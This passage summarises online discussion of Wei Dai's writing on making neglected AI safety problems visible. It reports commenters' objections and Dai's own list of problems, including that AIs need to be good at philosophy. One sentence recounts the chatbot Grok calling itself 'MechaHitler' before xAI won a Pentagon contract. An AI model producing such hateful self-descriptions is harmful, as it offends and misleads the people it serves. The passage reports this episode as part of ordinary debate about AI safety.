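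One commenter doubted the assumption that visible problems stop anyone. In 2025, the chatbot Grok made headlines by calling itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with its developer, xAI. The commenter also suggested that some problems may be neglected for good reason. If so, Dai's advice would move talented people from urgent work to fruitless reflection. Another commenter thought Dai had identified the wrong mechanism. He said that progress on visible problems often makes the hidden ones worse, and his main example was training on human approval.

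*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists problems that Dai has tried to make visible over the years. One is that AIs need to be good at philosophy, both to help with safety research and to avoid catastrophic philosophical mistakes after people have built very capable AI. Dai felt somewhat hopeless about explaining all the problems to the people who matter. He hopes future AI advisers might understand them even if leaders don't, but he adds that many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy too.
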